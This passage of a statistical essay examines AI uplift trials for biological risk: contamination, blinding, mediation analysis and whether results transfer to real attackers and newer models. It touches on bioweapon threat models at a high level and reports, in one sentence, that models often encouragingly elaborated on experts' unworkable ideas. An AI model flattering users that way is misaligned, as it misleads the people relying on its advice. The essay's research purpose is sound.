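Updates also make it harder to compare tasks. RNA quantification opened on day 23, so GPT-5 was available for 12 of its 17 days. Most attempts at micropipetting came long before GPT-5 was released. If AI had helped more with one task than the other, the newer model could have been why. Comparing the AI arm before and after the release would not settle this, because participants were also gaining experience.

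Active Site could at least date its changes, but developers do not always announce them. One interviewee, who worked on a cybersecurity trial, said that a public model could run code and install tools while the team was designing the experiment. The same model later refused more requests, and the team could no longer obtain the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed, labelled version for the length of a study. This makes the treatment clear, though a long trial may then test a model that few people still use. To measure how much the new model adds, researchers can randomly assign some participants to keep the old one.

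### When participants affect one another

The control participant in the first section who picks up tips from a friend in the AI arm is an example of interference. That person benefits from the model without using it, and will truthfully report no AI use in a survey. If AI adds 20 points for the people who have it and their tips add 5 for the control arm, the measured effect is 15. The complier formula can't correct this, because the control arm's recorded AI use is zero.

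Tips can also spread within an arm. Suppose one person with AI finds a method that works and shows it to everyone nearby. Several successes then depend on a single discovery, and an analysis that counts them separately will be too confident. For groups of m people whose results have a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Active Site's two arms, each with a morning and an afternoon session, formed four groups of about 38. With a correlation of only 0.02, the factor would be 1 + 37 × 0.02 = 1.74, and 153 participants would provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. (The 0.02 is an illustration. Hong and colleagues do not report a correlation.)

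Active Site reduced the risk of tips passing between arms by giving each arm its own laboratory space. But if each arm keeps the same room throughout, a contaminated incubator in one room could look exactly like an effect of AI, and no statistical formula can separate the two. Having the arms swap rooms halfway through would help.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends randomising whole groups when people can't avoid influencing one another. In a hacking trial with 20 classes, for example, ten would get AI and ten would not. Students could then share tips within a class without spoiling the comparison, and differences between rooms would tend to cancel out. However, the estimate would be less precise than if students were randomised individually. If results within classes are strongly correlated, precision depends more on the number of classes than on the number of students, and few hazard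 trials could recruit 20 groups.

### When participants know which arm they are in

Participants know whether they have a chatbot. People with AI may try harder because they expect to succeed, or work less carefully because they expect the model to catch their mistakes. People without it may feel disadvantaged. The resulting differences, known as expectancy effects, are real effects of assignment, but they need not come from the model's output.

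Whether the effects of participants' expectations count as bias depends on what the trial is meant to estimate. An attacker with AI also knows that they have it, so a realistic estimate of the effect of access should include the added confidence, but an estimate of the quality of the model's advice should exclude it. Expectations may also differ between a trial and real life, particularly if the novelty of taking part wears off.

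Hong and colleagues asked participants to rate their workload. Effort ratings averaged 5.7 in both arms in the first week, and 5.1 with AI and 5.4 without in the last week, so there is little evidence that one arm tried harder. Performance ratings in the first week averaged 5.8 with AI and 5.0 without, a gap of about three standard errors if nearly everyone answered, although the paper describes these ratings as similar too. Participants' arm may therefore have affected how well they thought they were doing. Over the following weeks, the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped, while the AI arm became less convinced that it did.

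Researchers could try to hide the assignment by giving everyone a chatbot and connecting half of them to a weaker model. The trial would then estimate the difference between two models, and participants might still guess which one they had. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests the milder step of giving the control arm the same interface with the AI features disabled, which removes differences in layout but not in participants' expectations.

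Researchers can much more easily hide the arm assignments from the people who judge the results. In the Active Site trial, two couriers collected samples labelled only with a code and shuffled those from both arms together before anyone tested them. Only the couriers knew who was in which arm, and they played no part in the assessment or analysis. A count of living cells also depends little on the assessor's opinion.

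Written attack plans are harder to disguise, because a specialist may recognise a chatbot's prose and mark it up or down. Researchers can put every plan into the same format and shuffle the order, then ask the graders to guess which plans came from the AI arm. If they guess well, the blinding has failed. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends measuring how closely graders agree, but graders who all like fluent prose will agree with one another and still favour the AI arm.

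### How much do the interviews add?

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 researchers and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The studies they discussed had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Six were about biology, and seven dealt in some way with the worst an attacker might do. Three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons, so the interviews cover some experience that published papers leave out.

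The paper groups the difficulties into nine challenges and rates how specific each is to language models. Only one, a treatment that changes during the study, gets the highest rating. Contamination, expectancy and the choice of control condition get the middle rating, which means that other fields have faced the problem but their usual remedies are not enough. This rating seems too pessimistic for contamination in supervised laboratories, since only 4 of the 69 control participants who answered Active Site's survey admitted using AI. It is more convincing for contamination among people working at home.

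The interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The paper does not count how many trials had each problem, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company, although companies run many of the trials that affect decisions about releasing models. Hong and another member of the Active Site team also helped write the paper, so it isn't fully independent of their trial. The paper leaves out statistical precision because interviewees raised other concerns, but within a year Active Site had published a trial whose main weakness was that too few people finished.

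### What reporting standards can fix

One interviewee complained that companies often don't say, in the reports they publish with their models, whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Three sets of standards now call for more detail.

*STREAM* covers reports on chemical and biological evaluations. Its checklist includes the exact model version, the safeguards in place and how the developer chose the human comparison group. These items would expose an undated model update or a vague control condition. But the checklist is designed for benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on human trials in an appendix, and it has no item on dropout or on AI use in the control arm. It is also explicitly a standard for the quality of reports, so a badly designed study could meet it in full.

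CONSORT 2025 is the current edition of the checklist that medical researchers use to report randomised trials. Hong and colleagues state that their study satisfies it, and their paper includes a CONSORT-style diagram showing the number of participants at each stage from random assignment to analysis. Readers need those counts to work out that the attendance rule removed 13 people from one arm and 12 from the other, and to calculate Lee's bounds.

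The 33 recommendations in *Principles and Guidelines* address AI trials most directly. Intention to treat should be the main analysis, with the complier effect as a secondary check. Researchers should track AI use with logs rather than rely on memory, and state who was blinded, including participants, graders and analysts. For new claims about AI, the document recommends a p-value below 0.005, so neither 0.059 nor 0.025 would be enough for cell culture. The stricter threshold protects against false alarms, but keeping the same 80% power takes about 70% more participants, which is a serious drawback when the greater fear is missing a real danger. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves research.

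Full reporting works best against problems that arise when researchers choose which results to present. If they register the intention-to-treat analysis in advance and publish both results, they can't present the p-value of 0.025 as though it were the only one. Full reporting also lets readers recalculate an effect under different assumptions about dropout or contamination.

A report can't supply information that the trial never collected. Hong and colleagues disclosed that seven control participants gave no answer about AI use, but readers still don't know whether those seven used it. A report also can't reveal which tips participants exchanged, blind participants to an arm they already knew, or recover a model version that the developer has withdrawn. If one arm worked in a faulty room throughout, even a complete description of the fault wouldn't separate its effect from that of AI. Researchers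 have to deal with these threats when they design the trial.

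## Can a trial show why AI helped or failed to help?

A randomised uplift trial assigns people access to AI, but they choose how often to ask, which model to ask and whether to believe the answer. Comparing the arms therefore estimates the effect of access. Any comparison of people by how they used AI is observational, even within a randomised trial. Skill confounds it, because skill influences both how people use a model and how well they perform.

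### Did people who used AI more do better?

In the Active Site trial, some people in the AI arm barely used the models, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text). Hong and colleagues tested whether heavier users were more likely to succeed at cell culture. In a test they had not specified in advance, each extra standard deviation of average tokens per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). For the number of images people uploaded, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52).

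The paper concludes that people who used the models more "did not perform better", and takes this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. That conclusion is too strong. About 69% of the AI arm succeeded at cell culture, so an odds ratio of 1.39 corresponds to a success rate of about 75% for someone whose use was one standard deviation above average, with an interval from 61% to 86%.

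A much larger trial would narrow that interval without settling what heavy use does. Suppose an AI arm has 80 people, half of them weak and half strong, and that heavy and light users both succeed 60% of the time. Two opposite stories produce exactly this result:

| Participants | Story 1: light users | Story 1: heavy users | Story 2: light users | Story 2: heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% of 10 people | 50% of 30 people | 50% of 30 people | 30% of 10 people |
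| Strong | 70% of 30 people | 90% of 10 people | 90% of 10 people | 70% of 30 people |
| Everyone | 60% of 40 people | 60% of 40 people | 60% of 40 people | 60% of 40 people |

In the first story, less skilled participants ask the AI more questions because they are struggling, and heavy use raises anyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points. In the second, more skilled participants ask more because they know how to, and heavy use lowers anyone's chance by 20 percentage points, perhaps because they waste time following up wrong answers.

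An analyst who knew which participants were weak and which were strong could distinguish between these explanations. But the relevant skill includes knowing how to question a model, which is hard to measure. Self-reported experience with language models did not predict success in cell culture within the AI arm (odds ratio 0.78, 0.46 to 1.31). Success may also affect how much people use the models, because the token counts cover the whole study and people who finished cell culture early had more time to ask about other tasks.

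### How often did participants have a workable plan?

In molecular cloning, the one task on which the AI arm did worse, participants choose materials and a method on a computer before they go to the bench. Hong and colleagues counted how many people passed each step. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials and 56 of those requested the correct ones, but only 12 finished the task. By that count, most people knew what to do but failed at the bench work.

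Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that many of the 56 participants had requested several sets of materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore recoded each participant by the materials they used in their last attempt.

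| Stage of molecular cloning, AI arm | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose correct materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | not coded | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 21% (12 of 56) | up to 41% (12 of 29) |

The recoding is strong evidence that many people failed before hands-on skill could have made a difference. Of the 60 who requested materials, 31 ended the trial with a plan that could not have worked. The models seem to have been one cause, since the transcripts show that they frequently gave incorrect advice. Hindustan Times quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

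The 41% figure is less certain. It comes from only 29 people, so its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%. Those 29 were also a selected group, because they produced a workable plan when many others with the same models did not. They may have been more careful or better at biology, which would also have made them more likely to succeed in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the other 31 would have failed anyway.

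Coding people by their last attempt may also inflate the hands-on success rate. Someone who began with the right materials, failed at the bench and then switched to the wrong ones would be counted as having a bad plan. If ten of the 31 had done that, the rate would be 12 of 39, or 31%.

These counts cover only the AI arm, so they can't show whether the models' errors left people worse off than the internet alone would have. People without AI also choose wrong materials, and answering the question would require recoding the control arm's notebooks by the same rule. Hong and colleagues compared the arms on the original measure. The AI arm submitted its first requests sooner, but the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates. The recoding exposed a flaw in that measure, so this comparison doesn't answer the question either.

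Rodriguez and colleagues also tested newer models and report that the 2026 models avoid several consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made and cope much better with low-quality prompts. They infer that future trials could find greater uplift. Their counts allow a rough guess at how much better advice might have raised the success rate on this task. If all 31 people with unworkable plans had received correct ones and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished, compared with the actual rates of 16% with AI and 18% without. If all 31 were too unskilled to finish, correct plans would have changed nothing. Tests of the models' answers can't show where in that range the true effect lies, because no novice carried those answers out.

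### Tacit knowledge or bad advice?

Many people predicted that AI would do little for novices in a laboratory, because success there depends on tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, define this as skills and insights that people have but find hard to document or teach. It includes physical skills like muscle memory, expert judgement that is unwritten or hard to find, and knowledge that belongs to teams rather than individuals.

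The Active Site trial provides good evidence for this explanation. Even after the recoding, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, as one would expect if people needed to see a technique rather than read about it. A related argument in Hindustan Times is that knowing why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix it next time, is an essential skill that a textbook alone can't provide. Even perfect written instructions from a model would leave a novice without that skill.

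The argument that bad advice was the problem starts from which tasks people found hard. Cell culture depends heavily on manual technique and a trained eye, yet 55% of the control arm managed it. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge would make the task difficult. Far fewer people completed molecular cloning, where the choice of plan mattered more. The transcripts fit this pattern, since participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get correct recommendations for cloning.

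Jia and colleagues add that tacit knowledge is a spectrum rather than a single barrier. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. To show how common the basic skills are, they cite about 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a biological engineering competition each year. But most of those students had teachers. Active Site's participants had no one to ask, so the figures are better evidence that people can learn these skills than that they can learn them alone. (SecureBio published both this essay and the transcript analysis, and Mak worked on both.)

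Active Site attributes the low success rates in both arms to hard tasks, a compressed timeframe and participants' inexperience. Those are reasons why few people finished, but uplift is a difference between arms. To explain a small difference, we need to know why AI did not remove the obstacles that both arms faced. One possibility is that the main obstacle was a lack of tacit knowledge, which text can't supply. Another is that text could have removed the obstacle, but the models' advice was wrong.

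For molecular cloning, the recoded counts suggest that both obstacles were large:

12/77 = 29/77 × 12/29

or 16% = 38% × 41%. The first factor is the share of people who had a workable plan, and the second is the share of those who carried it out. Under the original coding, the factors were 73% and 21%, which made hands-on skill look like much the bigger problem. With the new ones, perfect hands would have raised completion to at most 38%, because nobody could succeed with the wrong plan. That is close to the 32% that correct plans might have produced. The counts therefore don't favour either explanation clearly, and they concern only one task.

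A model's errors are also hard to separate from its user's. A model may answer correctly when it has enough context and wrongly when the question is vague. In METR (2026), Luca Righetti points out that the Active Site trial measured the combination of a model's capability and participants' ability to use it. Suppose an older model is right 30% of the time when people ask poor questions and 80% when they ask good ones, while a newer model is right 80% and 90% of the time. Starting from the older model and poor questions, either better questions or the newer model would add 50 percentage points, but both together would add only 60, so there is no correct way to divide the blame between the user and the model.

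### Comparisons with experts and with AI alone

The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues invites two other causal readings that its assignment doesn't support. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28% and experts without it scored 22%. The gap combines the effect of AI with the effect of expertise:

28 − 22 = (28 − 5) − (22 − 5) = 23 − 17

where 5% is the score of novices without AI. The 23 points come from comparing novices under the two conditions. The 17 points come from the unrandomised comparison of experts with novices, in which the experts had less time. If more time would have raised their scores, 17 understates the value of expertise. On a test of molecular biology, experts kept their lead, at 33% against 25%, so the claim that AI lifts novices above experts also depends on the subject.

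The comparison with AI alone has different problems. On the same molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants were not getting the best out of the models. This is plausible, and the comparison has the advantage that the score for AI alone doesn't depend on any participant's skill. But novices wrote their own prompts and used a mix of stronger and weaker models, while the researchers tested the standalone models with a standard prompt and scoring format. The gap may partly reflect which models people chose. It doesn't show that novices would have scored 49% by copying the answers they received.

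On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the order reversed, with novices using AI scoring 28%, against 21% for the best model alone and 11% for the average model. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on such questions. But a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, which may also explain the result. The researchers stopped collecting data for the exam early because of this.

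They also found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A participant might reasonably defer more when a model gives a clear and convincing answer, which may happen mostly on questions that are easy for the model. Suppose half the questions are easy, and people get 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, whether or not they defer. If easy questions make up 80% of those on which people defer and 20% of the rest, people will be right 58% of the time when they defer and 22% when they don't, so deferring will look very useful even though it makes no difference.

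### What mediation analysis assumes

Zhang and colleagues infer that error correction may explain more of the improvement with AI than explanation does. Responses written with AI showed major error correction more often, by 37 percentage points, though the interval was wide (6 to 67). The rate at which people explained things independently hardly changed. But showing that AI changes both error correction and accuracy doesn't show that one caused the other. The inference also gets little support from participants, only 12% of whom rated error detection the most useful kind of help.

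Mediation analysis is the formal version of this inference. It tries to divide an effect into an indirect part, which passes through an intermediate step called a mediator, and a direct part, which does not. Let M(1) and M(0) be the mediator a person would have with and without AI, and let Y(z, m) be their result with AI status z and mediator m. Then

total effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

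The first term is the indirect effect and the second is the direct effect. Both contain Y(1, M(0)), the result a person would get with AI if the mediator kept the value it would have had without AI. When AI changes the mediator, analysts can't observe that result in any trial, so they have to infer it from other people.

Attributing AI's effect to a mediator requires that, among people in the same arm with the same measured baseline traits, the mediator is as good as randomly assigned. This is part of the assumption statisticians call sequential ignorability. Randomising access to AI identifies the effect of AI on the mediator and on the result. It doesn't make the assumption true, so it doesn't identify the effect of the mediator on the result.

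Here is an invented trial with 100 people in each arm, in which the mediator is whether someone writes a detailed plan:

| Arm | Success among people with a plan | Success among people without one | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% of 30 people | 20% of 70 people | 29% |
| AI | 50% of 60 people | 20% of 40 people | 38% |

A standard mediation analysis would attribute the whole 9-point effect to planning, because AI leads an extra 30% of people to write a plan and a plan appears to add 30 points (0.3 × 30 = 9).

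But the same figures could arise if plans were useless. Suppose 30 people are skilled, always write plans and succeed 50% of the time in either arm. Another 40 never write plans, ignore the model and succeed 20% of the time. The last 30 follow the model's advice, which leads them to write plans and separately, at the bench, raises their success rate from 20% to 50%. They would have gained just as much without the plans. The indirect effect is then zero, and no analysis of the table can distinguish this case from the first reading.

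Measuring skill before assignment makes the assumption more believable, but it leaves out traits such as willingness to take a model's advice, which may only become visible once people have the model. Analysts can instead calculate how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to overturn their conclusion, and publish the result alongside the estimate.

### Randomising the suspected cause

A more reliable way to learn why AI helped or failed is to randomise the suspected reason. For the dispute over tacit knowledge, researchers could give everyone AI, then randomly assign half of them a correct written plan and, independently, half of them hands-on teaching. On a harmless stand-in task, an expert could check the model's advice and correct it before the participant starts work. The explanations predict different patterns, illustrated here with invented figures that start from the 16% who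 completed molecular cloning:

| Main obstacle | AI only | AI and corrected plan | AI and hands-on teaching | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 16% | 45% | 18% | 50% |
| Lack of hands-on skill | 16% | 20% | 36% | 50% |
| Both, each enough to cause failure | 16% | 24% | 24% | 60% |

This would also fix the weakness in the 41% figure, which describes only the 29 novices who found a workable plan themselves. Everyone in the corrected-plan groups would start with a workable plan, so their success rate would describe novices in general.

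Researchers also need to randomise training in AI use. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies give stronger and more frequent training, but if everyone receives it, as everyone received Active Site's four-hour course, researchers can't tell what the training contributed. They could instead train a random half of the AI arm and give the other half a course of the same length on an unrelated subject, so that time and attention don't differ between the groups.

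Researchers can also estimate the effect of heavy use by randomising encouragement to use the AI. Suppose they send reminders to a random half of the AI arm, which raises the share of heavy users from 40% to 60% and the success rate by 2 percentage points. If reminders affect success only through heavier use, and never discourage it, we can apply the complier formula from the discussion of control participants who secretly use AI. The estimated effect of heavy use is then 2 / 0.2 = 10 percentage points among people whom a reminder persuades to become heavy users.

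To find out whether better models would have helped, researchers can assign people to use an older model, a newer model or only the internet. The models will differ in speed and style as well as accuracy, so this measures the effect of switching models rather than of accuracy alone. For tests on a computer, researchers could also require another group to submit the model's answer unchanged. Comparing that group with people who could edit the answer would show whether human judgement improved the results.

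METR says adding another model to a trial is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants, because most of the costs are fixed. The loss of precision is a bigger drawback. Dividing Active Site's 153 participants among three arms would leave 51 in each and widen the interval for any comparison by about 22%. Correct plans might have raised cloning success from 16% to 32%, but detecting that gain with 80% power would take about 110 people with corrected plans and 110 without.

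## Do the results carry over to real attackers and newer models?

Developers and governments use uplift trials to judge what attackers could do with AI, but the participants aren't attackers. Using the results this way means applying them to different people doing a different task, probably with a newer model. Statisticians call this transport, and random assignment doesn't justify it.

### Adjusting for a different mix of people

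If the effect of AI depends on skill, the average effect in a target group is

Σ P*(s) × τ(s)

where P*(s) is the share of the target group at skill level s, τ(s) is the average effect of AI at that level, and Σ means adding up over all the levels.

Suppose AI raises success rates by 5 percentage points for low-skilled people and 25 points for high-skilled people. In a trial where 80% of participants are low-skilled, the average effect is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 points. In a target group where only 30% are low-skilled, it is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 25 = 19 points. The trial's estimate of 9 points would be correct for its own participants but less than half the effect in the target group.

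Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the trial had 100 participants, the 20 skilled ones would carry 70% of the weight, and the standard error would be about 1.6 times that of the unweighted average. The unweighted average would have the same standard error with only 39 participants.

### When the formula works

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a researcher who wants to apply the results of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York. If New Yorkers are older, but the treatment has the same effect on people of a given age in both cities, the researcher can reweight the Los Angeles results to match New Yorkers' ages. Now suppose the researcher recorded language skills instead of age, and that these matter only because they go with age. If language skills differ between the cities, the results need adjusting when the reason is that New Yorkers are older,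 but not when New Yorkers are the same age and simply learn languages younger. The researcher can't tell from the data on language skills which explanation is right.

A measure of skill in an uplift trial can fail in the same way. Suppose AI adds 25 points for people who are good at bench work and 5 for everyone else, but the researchers record only whether people have a biology degree. Suppose also that 20% of the graduates in the trial are good at bench work, compared with 80% of those in the target group. The average effect among graduates is then 9 points in the trial and 21 in the target group, so weighting the trial results by degree would wrongly apply the 9-point effect to the target group's graduates.

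Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) list the assumptions needed to apply a trial's results to a different group of people in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*. Researchers must measure every trait that changes the treatment's effect, and the trial must include people across the full range of those traits in the target group. The treatment must also work the same way in both settings, which is doubtful if attackers have a newer model.

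*Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers' needs* explains that researchers need to know how common the traits are in the target group as well as in the trial. Medical researchers can often get this from patient records, but nobody has comparable records of would-be attackers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values. In the example above, the effect is 5 + 20q points, where q is the share of attackers with high skill. If q is between 10% and 90%, the effect is between 7 and 23 points.

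Weighting participants differently cannot help with a type of person who was never in the trial. Active Site admitted only novices, so its data provide no estimate for professional virologists. When eligibility rules exclude people, *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations* recommends refining the target group to avoid excessive extrapolation, which for Active Site would mean making claims only about novices.

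A malicious beginner could gain exactly as much from AI as a participant with the same skill, patience and money, so malice alone might not matter. But the attackers who worry governments most are likely to be more determined or better funded than any volunteer, and either trait could change how much AI helps. No participant had both years to work and a private laboratory, so reweighting the participants cannot represent an attacker who has both.

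Even when the traits match, the predicted effect on attackers depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 20% in a trial, and attackers would succeed 30% of the time without it. Their predicted success rate with AI is 40% if AI adds the same 10 percentage points, 49% if the odds ratio is the same, and 60% if AI doubles the rate again. The trial can't show which of these measures stays constant between the groups.

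### How a trial differs from an attack

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer listing threats to a result over stating the assumptions that would justify using it, because a list looks prudent and an explicit assumption invites criticism. In an uplift trial, a difference between the trial and a real attempt matters only if it changes the gap between the arms, so a list of threats is of limited use unless researchers also state whether each one would widen or narrow that gap.

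| Feature of the trial | Probable effect on measured uplift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paid volunteers | Unknown | Determination could add to the benefit of AI or replace it |
| Time limit | Unknown | Extra time could help either arm more |
| Harmless stand-in task | Unknown | The real task could give AI more to contribute or defeat both arms |
| One route to the goal | Lowers it | Attackers can look for the route on which AI helps most |
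| Separate steps and supplied materials | Raises it in percentage points, but may lower the ratio | Every extra obstacle makes success rarer in both arms |
| Safeguards switched off | Raises it, compared with a public product | Attackers using that product would face refusals |
| Little practice with AI | Lowers it | Attackers can spend months learning to use it |

Active Site's bonus appears to have rewarded volunteers for completing the study rather than for succeeding at the tasks. A determined attacker would try harder than these volunteers, with or without a model. That persistence might make AI more useful, because the attacker would test more of its suggestions, or less useful, because the attacker would eventually have found the answers online.

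Lengthening a trial can increase or decrease the measured effect of AI. Suppose people without AI need between 8 and 24 weeks to finish a task, spread evenly over that range, and AI cuts everyone's time by a quarter. After 8 weeks, AI has raised the completion rate by 17 percentage points. After 16 weeks the difference is 33 points, and after 24 weeks it is zero because everyone in both arms has finished. Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks, and a longer one could have found a larger or smaller effect.

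Researchers have little choice but to use harmless stand-ins because, according to Hindustan Times, making the components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. The newspaper also reports that no public experiment has shown whether AI can help people make disease-causing agents, which may need different handling from the harmless virus in Active Site's trial. If the real task is harder, AI could help more, or nearly all participants in both arms could fail.

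A study also has to limit the routes participants can take. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on routes nobody studied. Suppose there are five routes to the same harmful result, and AI raises the chance of success on them by 0, 0, 2, 5 and 20 percentage points. A trial of one route chosen at random would find an average gain of 5.4 points, but an attacker who could identify the route where AI helps most would gain 20.

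Unlike Active Site's participants, an attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together. Suppose AI raises success at the bench from 10% to 20%, but only 10% of people could reach the bench without help. If AI doesn't change that share, overall success rises from 1% to 2%, a gain of 1 point rather than 10. If AI also doubles the share who reach the bench, overall success rises from 1% to 4%. That 3-point gain is still smaller than the gain at the bench, but the risk ratio is 4 rather than 2.

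AI could also help after the laboratory work. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most evaluations cover designing and producing a pathogen, while researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a nerve agent, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed far fewer people than it might have because the cult released the sarin badly. A laboratory trial can't measure whether AI would have helped the cult with the release.

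A trial with the safeguards switched off is a poor guide to what people could get from a protected product, but a better guide to an open model of similar ability, which users can run without the developer's filters. Even so, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", partly because other people may build easier-to-use interfaces and laboratory tools around a model.

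A trial might also underestimate the danger if its participants have had little practice with AI. METR notes that 40% of participants in Active Site's AI arm never uploaded an image, although pictures may help with troubleshooting. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift at first and then succeed after six months of learning to use the tools.

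The known differences therefore don't all bias the estimate in the same direction, and no trial has measured how much each one changes it. Luca Righetti writes for METR that researchers don't yet know whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects on biology.

### Are novices the wrong people to study?

Critics of novice trials argue that experts will benefit first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. By the time a novice trial finds uplift, experts may have had dangerous help for months or years. The critics add that past attackers often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo had members with science degrees, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, to a US Army biodefence scientist.

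Hindustan Times quotes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War bioweapons programmes, as saying that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Expertise offers only partial protection, because when experts working with Anthropic's models proposed an unworkable idea, the model often elaborated on it encouragingly instead of suggesting something else.

The main reply is that novices are far more numerous. If people in both groups are equally likely to attempt an attack, then

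extra successful attacks = number of people × share who attempt one × uplift

Suppose there are 1,000 untrained adults for every trained biologist, and AI raises the success rate of biologists who attempt an attack by 20 percentage points. An uplift of 0.02 points among novices would then produce as many extra successful attacks. No feasible trial could detect an effect that small, and the Active Site result is compatible with an uplift of up to about 7 points. The large number of novices is a reason to worry about them, but it also makes a null result from a novice trial much less reassuring.

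Historical attacks don't settle the dispute. Before AI, untrained people who wanted to make a biological weapon mostly couldn't, so trained people would dominate the record even if most people who wanted to make one were untrained. Transformer reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet attacks are extremely rare. That suggests that few experts want to carry one out, or that expertise isn't enough, but it is little evidence of how many untrained people would try if AI removed the technical barrier.

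The two sides are partly answering different questions. If experts gain first, a trial of experts would be the better early warning, but an estimate of the total danger has to include novices because there are so many of them. An expert's attack might also do more harm, which the formula above leaves out. The existing trials don't show which group gains more. Joe Torres of Active Site told Hindustan Times that the field lacks good data on whether AI has the greatest impact when used by laboratory experts or by people who are especially good at using AI.

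Expert trials will be harder to run. METR points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, and that such studies need closer oversight. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting designs now.

### How quickly do results go out of date?

A trial measures one generation of models, and developers release new ones faster than researchers can finish a trial. Hindustan Times reports that four frontier models with better biological abilities came out in the six months Active Site took to publish its results. Newer models also avoid some of the mistakes that misled participants in Active Site's trial.

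OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly the company's agents improved in another field, AI research. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks they completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. A March result would have been badly out of date by October, although these are the company's own estimates and describe agents rather than people with AI.

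People's skill with AI also changes. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use a newly released model after a few years of practice. A trial conducted shortly before release measures only current use, but the decision to release a model depends on both.

A positive result tends to stay valid longer than a null one. If novices gained 15 points from a 2025 model that is still available, later models are unlikely to remove that danger unless safeguards improve or people without AI catch up. A finding that a 2025 model added almost nothing is much weaker evidence about its successors.

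### What does uplift mean when AI does most of the work?

Uplift trials are designed for tasks that a person does with help from AI. As agents become more capable, the person's share of the work shrinks, and the result with AI, Y(1), depends less on who the person is. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time for anyone who asks, people who would succeed 5% of the time alone gain 85 percentage points, and people who would succeed 60% of the time alone gain 30. Researchers could learn most of this by testing the agent alone and measuring how often people succeed without it.

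A human trial would still show whether people can obtain an AI agent, give it a workable goal and notice when it has failed. These questions are more urgent than whether a chatbot improves a novice's technique, because RAND found that agents can solve hacking challenges with little guidance. If an agent caused harm without anyone asking it to, a trial would have no human performance to compare.

Physical work may not remain an obstacle either. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which GPT-5 designed the details of more than 36,000 harmless protein experiments and an automated laboratory carried them out. Humans chose the objective and set the limits. The team made the protein for 40% less than the previous best reported cost. However, the largest improvement came when the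 team gave GPT-5 internet access and analysis tools and improved the biological ingredients at the same time, so we can't tell how much the model contributed and how much the humans did.

Agents also complicate measures of speed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many programmers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task is no longer a good measure. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand and three with an agent, but one person can supervise four agents. That person finishes four tasks in three hours instead of eight, but a trial that timed single tasks would show AI slowing people down, because each task takes 50% longer.

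### Can researchers keep the results current?

Righetti's proposal of a large trial every six months would at least shorten the gap. In his essay for METR, he also suggests a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as developers release new models. It would need to keep assigning some of them to the control arm. If researchers compared this year's AI users with last year's control group, they would count any general improvement in people's skills or in the internet as an effect of the new model.

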